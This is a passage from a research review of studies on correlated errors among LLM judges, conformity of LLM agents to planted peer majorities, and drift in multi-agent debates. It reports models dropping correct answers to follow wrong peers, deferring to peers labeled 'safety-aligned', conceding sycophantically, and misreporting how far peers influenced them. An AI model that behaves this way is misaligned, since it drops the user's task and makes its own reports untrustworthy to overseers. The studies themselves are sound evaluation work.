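*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the common assumption that agreement among models is a sign that an answer is right. It used nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which by the usual formula makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel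 was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On three other tests, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for items that people found difficult, which scored 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gaps between real panels and simulated independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

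Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because the answer key is the majority opinion of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items that divided them. That cannot explain the whole result, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two replies, where it was right 92.7% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes. This is probably too high, because Kohli drew each label independently from a pool, which leaves out any tendency of particular people to err together.

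Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into two parts. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. They accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, the two terms are 4.0% and 5.8%, for a total of 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings the total to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to about 17% instead would have the same effect, so replacing one model to make the pair more diverse doesn't help if the new model is noticeably less accurate.

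Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone revealed 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims to be false. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, such as two models that wrongly believe the castle is step-free and deny that it has stairs.

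### Choosing voters that fail differently

Using models from different companies varies their errors less than one might hope. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activity. Across 15 open models, one kind of probe showed a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. Yet shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with a second kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

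Differences in accuracy can also cancel the benefit. Chen formed every trio from 15 models. On average, a trio's vote scored 10 points below its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on easier ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

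Tieman and Markou chose which models would vote based on how the models write. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well each pair of models' replies compress together, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Replies with similar structure compress better together. From all 501,942 possible panels of five models, they took the 200 most varied and compared them with equally accurate panels on ten benchmarks. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed. The table shows the change per 100 questions.

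| Benchmark | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| WorldSense (simple described scenes) | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| BBEH-mini (difficult reasoning) | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| AIME (competition math) | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | +1.5 | −2.0 |
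| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | +2.6 | −2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| AGIEval (admission and licensing exams) | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average | +0.8 | −1.3 |

On average, wrong answers fell by about a tenth, from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100. Choosing panels whose replies differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam was the exception. The varied panels gave fewer wrong answers there but also fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Only about 12 in 100 questions got a correct majority from any of these panels, so disagreement probably prevented some of the few correct majorities as well as many wrong ones. That is an improvement if the user would rather have no answer than a doubtful one.

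Even when the most common answer could win with fewer than three votes, the varied panels scored 78.1%, compared with 84.7% for their best member. The researchers used separate questions to identify that member, so a user with a few hundred graded examples could do the same. Selecting for variety makes more sense without such examples, because it needs no answer key.

### Open requests and interaction

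Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Between pairs of models, errors on the same items correlated at about 0.65 once extreme items no longer dominated the calculation. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors.

These estimates, like Chen's mathematics problems, still have one right answer. A survey of the Saturday outing would need to count both how many models propose somewhere with steps and how often they name the same place. None of these studies did that. Manrique and colleagues collected written legal answers, but their 15-model vote covered only the multiple-choice questions.

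The surveys also cannot show what happens when models read one another's answers. They establish only that models make many of the same mistakes at round 0, before they see those answers.

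## Experiments that control what an agent sees of its peers

A researcher can test how an agent responds to its peers' answers by writing those answers and changing one thing about them at a time. The agent reads a question and answers attributed to other participants, who in many of these experiments do not exist, and then replies. All but one of the experiments below score answers against a key or a program's test results. They show whether peers make an agent more or less correct, but none of them tests whether an agent keeps following a user's constraints.

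### Planted majorities

These experiments are modeled on a study of people that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. A volunteer sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same plainly wrong answer before the volunteer spoke. Volunteers gave that answer too on about 32% of those trials. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a majority of three was enough to produce the full effect.

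Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave language models the role of the human volunteer in a conformity experiment. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and six planted peers answer before the model does. In the simplest test, all the peers give a wrong answer. In another, they answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong, to test whether a good record makes the model trust them. In a third, peers who got the earlier questions wrong answer the last one correctly.

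The main results cover five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Of the questions the models had answered correctly alone, they missed 23.5% after peers with no track record answered wrongly, 31.3% after peers with a good record answered wrongly, and 47.2% after peers with a bad record answered correctly. Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last is closer to a measure of distrust, because the models gave up right answers that their peers had just repeated.

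Larger models were more selective about when they followed their peers. When its peers were right, Qwen2 7B switched to the right answer on 98.7% of the questions it had missed alone, but when they were wrong, it switched to a wrong answer on 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. For Qwen2 72B the figures were 56.1% and 28.9%. Asking a model whether its peers influenced it is an unreliable way to measure that influence. Among answers that had changed under peer influence, Llama 3 70B reported the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260.

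In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani ran a stricter version on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right were kept. It then saw each of those questions again with answers from seven participants, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. The models adopted that letter 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when prompted to reason before answering.

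These rates are below Asch's 32%, but the tasks differ too much for a general comparison with people. On Asch's line task, five of the 12 models exceeded 32% when they answered without reasoning. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Size seems to matter mainly because larger models can solve more of the questions. In the same study, each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, and size alone did not significantly predict a model's average conformity when it answered without reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found no relation between size and conformity among 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge,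 54.8% on graduate-level science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts such as dates. An agent can check its peers' answer to a calculation by redoing it, but has no similar way to check a date it only half remembers.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which are probably easier to overturn. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers the model had kept when one peer was wrong. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on the graduate-level questions.

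### Allies and labels

In Asch's experiment, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The evidence for a similar effect in language models is mixed. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven participants give the correct answer, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed a little less, and five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when its supporters became a minority. In the study by Weng and colleagues, a lone dissenter helped Llama 3 70B but raised Qwen2 72B's error rate from about 30% to 39.9%.

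Hussain and Nielbo did find that a correct dissenter clearly helped, lowering conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. Their groups were smaller, so one voice counted for more, and they tested no models below 14 billion parameters. The benefit nearly vanished when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer from the majority's, so it came from the correct answer rather than from breaking unanimity. They also found that peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, while peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

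An agent may also weigh an answer by who gives it. Soffer and colleagues told the models they belonged to a group and labeled each participant as a member of the same group or another one. Averaged over three kinds of group, conformity was 16.7% when the wrong majority shared the model's group and 7.6% when it did not. Even arbitrary labels had an effect, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

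Models identified in the prompt as AI assistants followed a wrong majority of other AI assistants 17.4% of the time. Adding one human who gave the right answer raised this to 20.0%. In all three kinds of group, a correct participant from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. Unverified credentials also influenced the models. When the prompt didn't assign the model to a group, it followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the participants were labeled safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% if they were labeled as lacking that credential.

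Reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. The effects still matter for systems that save money by having agents answer without reasoning, because such systems often label messages with roles like "reviewer" or "lead", and a label could make an agent discount a correct warning.

### Current models and acceptable answers

Most of the models in these tests are well behind those of late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models in October, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in the experiment without an answer key. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to show how often it chose each word. It then chose from four options, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

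Ten participants raised a word's share of choices by an average of 49 percentage points when the model had itself sometimes offered that word. The rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average rise was 30 points for words that the model had never offered but that gave the sentence much the same meaning, and zero for words that changed the meaning. Five participants had about as much influence as ten.

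At least in this narrow task, current models therefore still readily follow their peers toward answers they find acceptable, but almost never toward answers they find unsuitable. If the outing agents behave the same way, a group that knows about the castle's stairs should resist recommending it. But it might still converge on the botanical garden when the museum would have suited the father better. An agent that doesn't know about the stairs would consider the castle acceptable, so it could follow its peers in recommending the castle and violate the constraint.

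### Agents that change their answers alone

BenchForm counts every wrong answer that follows a right one, so its rates include changes that the model would have made alone. Counting only switches to the wrong answer planted with the peers is more reliable, because it leaves out changes to other wrong answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU test, agents that abandoned their answer switched to the option their peers had named 83.6% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. A matched control that also runs the agent without its peers is more reliable still, because it shows how often the agent changes its answer alone.

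Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to five copies of GPT-4o. The experiment used 1,040 of the 1,048 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. It saw no peer responses in one run, the other four agents' answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

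The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Without the run in which agents reconsidered alone, a researcher might have attributed all of the 46.9% to peer influence. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer once the agent could see its peers. This is conformity in the strict sense, though some of it may still be chance, because each agent reconsidered alone only once and GPT-4o can answer the same request differently. On a separate set of science questions, identical first requests produced different answers 22.4% of the time.

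The 37% figure also depends on the wording and the model. On the science questions, asking GPT-4o to "answer this question again" changed 8.8% of its answers, and asking it to "reconsider" changed 16.7%. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made its answers more stable.

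### Corrections and new errors

Of the 960 answer changes by GPT-4o, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An agent can copy a correction only if a peer has the right answer, and about half the agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when working alone had no such peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared only agents that could copy a correction or an error from a peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. In that comparison, corrections were 8.8 percentage points more likely than new errors.

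Hao and colleagues varied the number of correct peers directly. They chose 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and would not correct on its own, then showed it four planted peer answers without reasons. GPT-4o got 5.6% of the questions right when no peer was correct, 14.0% when one was correct and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% when two were correct, and 89.2% when three were.

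Showing agents their peers' reasoning did not reliably move them toward the right answer. In 487 cases an agent kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers but adopted one of theirs after reading the reasoning. These included 146 corrections and 166 new errors. Hao and colleagues also planted a single wrong peer in 500 cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o followed the peer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% of the time when the answer came with a plausible but false explanation. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Because of how the researchers picked the cases, these rates are much higher than would be expected in an ordinary debate, but the increases suggest that a fluent explanation can spread a mistake as well as correct one.

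The group's final answer matters most to the user, and full debate improved it no more than reconsidering alone did. The majority vote was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions before any reconsideration. It was right on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and on the same share after they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others, while using 57% more text. Individual agents were right more often on the disputed questions after full debate, at 45.9% against 42.2%, but this produced no net gain in correct majorities.

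### How quickly disagreement disappears

Disagreement can be useful even if the majority is usually right, because it marks the cases most worth checking. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how long disagreement lasts in a debate. Seven models from seven providers, among them Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-max, judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct. The true answer came from running each program on a full set of tests. The models first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each, and then voted again.

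In the blind vote, the majority was right on 65.3% of the programs that split the panel four to three and on 85.5% of the rest, so a close vote meant the majority was more likely to be wrong. Debate removed this signal because the judges almost always ended up agreeing. On the 291 programs with a usable verdict from every judge in every round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round and reached 99.3% by the third. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs.

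The blind majority was wrong on 24 of these programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of the 24. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22, all of them unanimously. A system that sends split decisions to a person could have caught 16 of the errors before the debate and none afterward. Unanimous wrong verdicts also increased in a smaller study of mathematics problems, from one to seven after a single round.

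Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 possible substitutions, always for the better, but those eight involved only two programs. After the debate it changed none, because a single vote can change the result only when the panel is split four to three, and by the second debate round the panel was not split that way on any program.

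On a slightly larger set of programs, 96.3% of the flips in the first debate round went toward the majority that the judge had seen. That looks like nearly pure conformity, but Shu's controls suggest otherwise. Shu repeated the round with different parts of the peer information missing or replaced, and compared the results on 280 programs:

| What the judges saw before voting again | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Share of the rise under full debate |
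|---|---|---|
| Blind vote, for comparison | 43.2% | |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, only a request to look again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Letting the judges reconsider without seeing their peers produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. The judges changed roughly the same number of verdicts in every version, so most of those who changed without seeing any peers must still have moved toward the majority. Since the majority was usually right, many dissenters may have just corrected a slip. The 96.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the peers influenced anyone. Showing the judges their peers' real verdicts added 6.1 points of unanimity beyond what reconsidering alone produced, and showing the reasons added another 4.3.

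The test with random verdicts is weaker evidence than it first appears. In it, 89.5% of flips went toward the random majority, which Shu interprets as judges following whatever they see. But judges who were already drifting toward "correct" would have produced a similar result, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real judges' habits. A judge who saw six of them would see a majority for "correct" about 99% of the time when there was no tie.

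Shu also had to leave out many of the hardest cases. A program dropped out as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, and 277 of the 600 had dropped out by the end of the first debate round. The blind panel had split four to three on 31.1% of those, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. Shu followed the same programs throughout, which avoids exaggerating the effect of debate by comparing the 25.0% unanimity of all 600 programs with the 93.8% of the survivors, but the results then describe mostly easy cases. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. With that model excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

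A system can preserve disagreement as a warning sign by saving the agents' blind votes and checking close ones before any agent reconsiders. Limiting the debate to one round would not help much, because most of the disagreement is gone after the first round.

### Debate compared with revising alone

Hao and colleagues found that debate and solitary reconsideration led to equally good group decisions. With smaller models and more rounds, debate can do worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents through three rounds followed by a vote. In one version, the agents read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In another, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone made a difference.

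| Model and test | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, academic subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

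Debate was never better than revising alone, though the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. A single Qwen agent answering once scored 25.6% on the arithmetic test. Debate more than doubled that score, but revising alone achieved the same improvement, which a study comparing debate only with a single answer would not have shown.

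The most dramatic result was Ministral's on arithmetic, where an agent with the right answer lost it 70.0% of the time after reading its peers. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote returned it on only 20.7%. Unrelated reasoning alone lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, so much of the damage had little to do with what the peers said about the problem. The 350-token limit on replies may also have contributed. The reported totals suggest that Ministral's replies averaged about 338 tokens in the debate, and the final answer came near the end, so some replies were probably cut off before they reached an answer. On the academic test, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral's agents lost a right answer only 14.8% of the time.

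Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute another puzzling result to the vote. After reading their peers' responses, Qwen's agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers to arithmetic problems and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones, yet the team did worse than the team whose members revised alone. The vote may be partly responsible, but these two rates cannot establish that, because they show that agents improved during the debate, and agents that revise alone can improve too.

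### Do peers spread more errors than they correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that peers do more harm than good. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with six planted peers that gave no reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when all six were right, an increase less than half as large.

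This comparison exaggerates the difference. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model misses are probably harder, so corrections are less likely to succeed. The divided group also favored the right answer, since three peers chose it and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Changing to six wrong peers reversed that preference, while changing to six right peers only strengthened it. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together than the increases. The models also varied widely. Qwen2.5 7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

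Experiments with planted peers show how an agent responds to a wrong majority, but not how often it will encounter one. Hao and colleagues used real peers for their main comparison and found slightly more corrections than new errors. Agents adopt good and bad answers in much the same way, and whether peers help or harm depends on which answers are available and how many peers support each one.

This makes it hard to prevent the harm without losing the benefit. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to make models more independent. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it switched to the right answer when its peers were correct. The prompts helped models keep right answers, but mainly by making them accept fewer corrections. Weng and colleagues had reported that asking Llama 3 70B to double-check its answer made it much more independent.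 With Hussain and Nielbo's version of that prompt, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Such a prompt improves overall accuracy only if the agent is right against unanimous wrong peers about twice as often as it is wrong against unanimous right ones. But when four equally capable peers all disagree with an agent, the agent is more often the one that is wrong, at least on questions where such agents usually do well.

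Reasoning before answering was the only method that improved both rates, and it did so only where a model could work out the answer for itself. In mathematics and the physical sciences, models that reasoned first kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no clear difference to either rate.

Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to protect the agents most at risk. They used the first round to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, new errors fell by 1.4 points and corrections by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The method could predict which agents were likely to change their answers, but not whether the changes would be for the better.

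When the researchers used the answer key to apply the prompt only to agents that were already right, accuracy in the high-risk group rose by 14.6 points. A system without an answer key can still sometimes check individual facts. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up information would help agents resist wrong peers without ignoring right ones, though they did not test this. For the Saturday outing, an agent could look up whether the castle has stairs before it reads how many of its peers recommend going there.

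## Debates followed round by round

A long debate gives agents more chances to correct or spoil an answer. Researchers can see which happens more often by scoring the group's answer against the original task after every round.

### A score for every round

Becker and colleagues, who introduced the term problem drift, call the change in score from one round to the next FOCUS. If M is a score between 0 and 1, then

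FOCUS(r) = M(answer after round r) − M(answer after round r − 1)

Suppose a group translates a sentence, and its answers score 0.80, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.82 over four rounds. FOCUS, the change in score from the previous round, is −0.06 in round 2, −0.03 in round 3 and +0.11 in round 4. The sum of these changes is the current score minus the first one. By round 3 the sum is −0.09, so the debate has drifted, and by round 4 it is +0.02, so the debate has recovered. A multiple-choice answer scores either 0 or 1, so a debate on such a question drifts when the group gives up the right answer it started with, and recovers if the group returns to that answer.

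In the main experiment, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debated for seven rounds, each playing a different expert, such as a lawyer, and voted on a solution at the end of every round. The debates covered three writing tasks, six sets of multiple-choice questions, and the instruction-following test IFEval.

| Task | Ended better than round 1 | Ended worse than round 1 | Drifting debates that recovered |
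|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| News summaries | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Filling in blanks (WinoGrande) | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
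| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |

On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than improved. Counting those that later recovered, 75% to 89% of debates drifted on the writing tasks, 21% on IFEval, and 7% to 16% on the multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 60.3% after round 1 to 55.7% after round 7, with the largest drop in round 2. Accuracy also fell when the agents used a consensus rule, and when Qwen2 7B replaced Llama. *L-MAD* (2026) found a similar gradual decline on legal reasoning with more rounds.

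The agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, but the debates went on long after that, and the agents were still prompted to improve the current solution. A system that stops at the first agreement would probably drift less. Round 1 also includes some discussion, because the agents speak in order and can read earlier messages, so the table doesn't compare debate with no debate. Becker and colleagues also didn't have agents revise alone for seven rounds, the kind of control that *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses, so repeated revision, rather than debate, may account for some of the decline.

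### What a falling score means

The high rates on writing tasks are partly a product of the measure, which counts any fall in score, however small. A score that moved at random, equally likely to rise or fall in each of the six later rounds, would drop below its starting point at some time in 77% of debates, which is about the rate Becker and colleagues found. But it would end below its starting point in only half of them. Translations ended lower in 70% of debates and higher in 13%, so random rewording does not explain the whole decline.

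Even a steady decline in score may be harmless. In one debate, the agents translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", and one agent then proposed changing "statement" to "claim" and "arrogant" to "presumptuous". A group that keeps replacing ordinary words with fancier ones will lose points if the reference translation uses ordinary words, even if the meaning stays the same.

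On multiple-choice questions, the falls reflect real errors, but the agents did not necessarily lose sight of the task. In one debate about the number of ways to allocate a student's cafeteria meals, all three agents chose the right option in round 1. In round 2, two of them second-guessed it and got stuck repeating themselves, and the group voted for a formula that was not among the five options. In another debate, the agents came closer to losing the task. They had to complete a sentence about why Jan dusts her dresser more often than her fan. They seem to have changed "easier to reach" into "harder to reach" and then picked the option that fit their version. This is the same kind of failure as a planner turning "must have no steps" into "accessible venue preferred".

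Eight specialists in language processing examined 170 drifting debates and could give each one several labels. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis or insignificant changes, in 43. Only 35 debates (21%) got the label for going off topic or not following instructions, which is the label closest to losing the user's request. The specialists found none of the listed errors in 29 debates. Only one specialist labeled each debate, reading just the round in which the score fell and the round before it, so how far the specialists would have agreed is unclear, and they could easily have missed a slow change over several rounds.

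Becker and colleagues also measured drift by topic, using numerical representations of text to compare the meaning of each round's messages with the task description. This measure had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024), so straying from the task's wording had little relation to losing accuracy. The measure is crude because agents may need quite different words to discuss part of a problem.

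FOCUS can also miss a lost objective. If the outing agents choose the castle in round 1 and praise it for six more rounds, the score never changes, and the debate counts as stable. IFEval provides the best evidence about constraints because its instructions are part of the request. About twice as many IFEval debates ended worse as ended better. Becker and colleagues suggest that the expert roles may sometimes have led agents to put their own preferences ahead of the instructions.

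Newer models might drift less, but the only test of this is hard to interpret. When GPT-5 mini debated 355 MMLU-Pro questions, 58.9% of debates ended worse than they began, and none kept a correct answer through all seven rounds. A capable model should keep its correct answers to many easy questions, so the experiment may have extracted or scored answers incorrectly.

### Detecting and repairing drift

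To detect drift without an answer key, Becker and colleagues built DRIFTJudge, in which the same model that plays the agents compares the solutions from two consecutive rounds and judges whether the later one is worse. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57% of the rounds in which the solution got worse and correctly passed 92% of the others. Those figures imply that in 1,000 rounds, about 24 would get worse. DRIFTJudge would catch 14 of them and raise about 78 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is only 15%. Its accuracy of 91% is lower than the roughly 98% that a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

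The researchers tested two repairs. DRIFTPolicy adds an agent that reads the discussion and tells the others how to improve it, while regeneration discards the bad round and generates it again. To test the repairs separately from the detector, the researchers used the answer key to decide when to apply them. Out of 373 MMLU-Pro debates, an average of 49.0 drifted without repair, 39.7 with feedback and 35.7 with regeneration. Those are reductions of 19% and 27%, both smaller than the 31% reported for DRIFTPolicy in the paper's abstract. Some of the benefit of regeneration is unsurprising, because a second try made only after a wrong answer can hardly do worse.

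The results were mixed when DRIFTJudge replaced the answer key. The table shows the change in MMLU-Pro accuracy, in percentage points, between rounds 1 and 7.

| Model and rule | No repair | Feedback | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, voting | −4.7 | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, consensus | −2.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, voting | −3.7 | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, consensus | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

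Qwen's debates under voting finished at 39.4% accuracy with feedback and 39.2% without any repair. The decline seems nearly eliminated with feedback mainly because the debates with feedback happened to start almost three points lower. In every case, accuracy after seven rounds was no higher than after one. Becker and colleagues object that stopping after one round would give up the improvement that 4% to 38% of debates make later. They are right, but without a reliable way to identify those debates, letting every debate continue will on average lose more accuracy than it gains.

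### How agreement spreads

When an agent abandons a right answer, peers that still hold it see one fewer agent agreeing with them in the next round, so each switch can make another more likely. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found this pattern in debates among small models. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and were more likely to do so in the second round than in the first.

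Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute such concessions to sycophancy, which in a debate means agreeing with other agents at the expense of the task. Their disagreement collapse rate covers debates in which the agents disagree at round 0 and at least one is right, and it measures the share in which at least one agent does not finish with the right answer. The name is a little misleading because the rate also counts disagreement that persists. For example, if two of three agents finish with the right answer, the debate counts as a collapse even though the majority vote is correct.

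Groups of two or three agents, built on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, debated for five rounds. In some runs the agents decided the answer themselves, and in others a Qwen judge chose among their answers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with the collapse rate in brackets.

| Agents | Best single model | Debate | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (63%) | 71.1% (46%) |
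| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62%) | 65.6% (37%) |
| One of each | 66.5% | 65.8% (55%) | 72.3% (42%) |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% (32%) | 72.8% (36%) |
| Three Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% (37%) | 66.3% (31%) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27%) | 74.2% (37%) |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5% | 70.4% (33%) | 72.3% (51%) |

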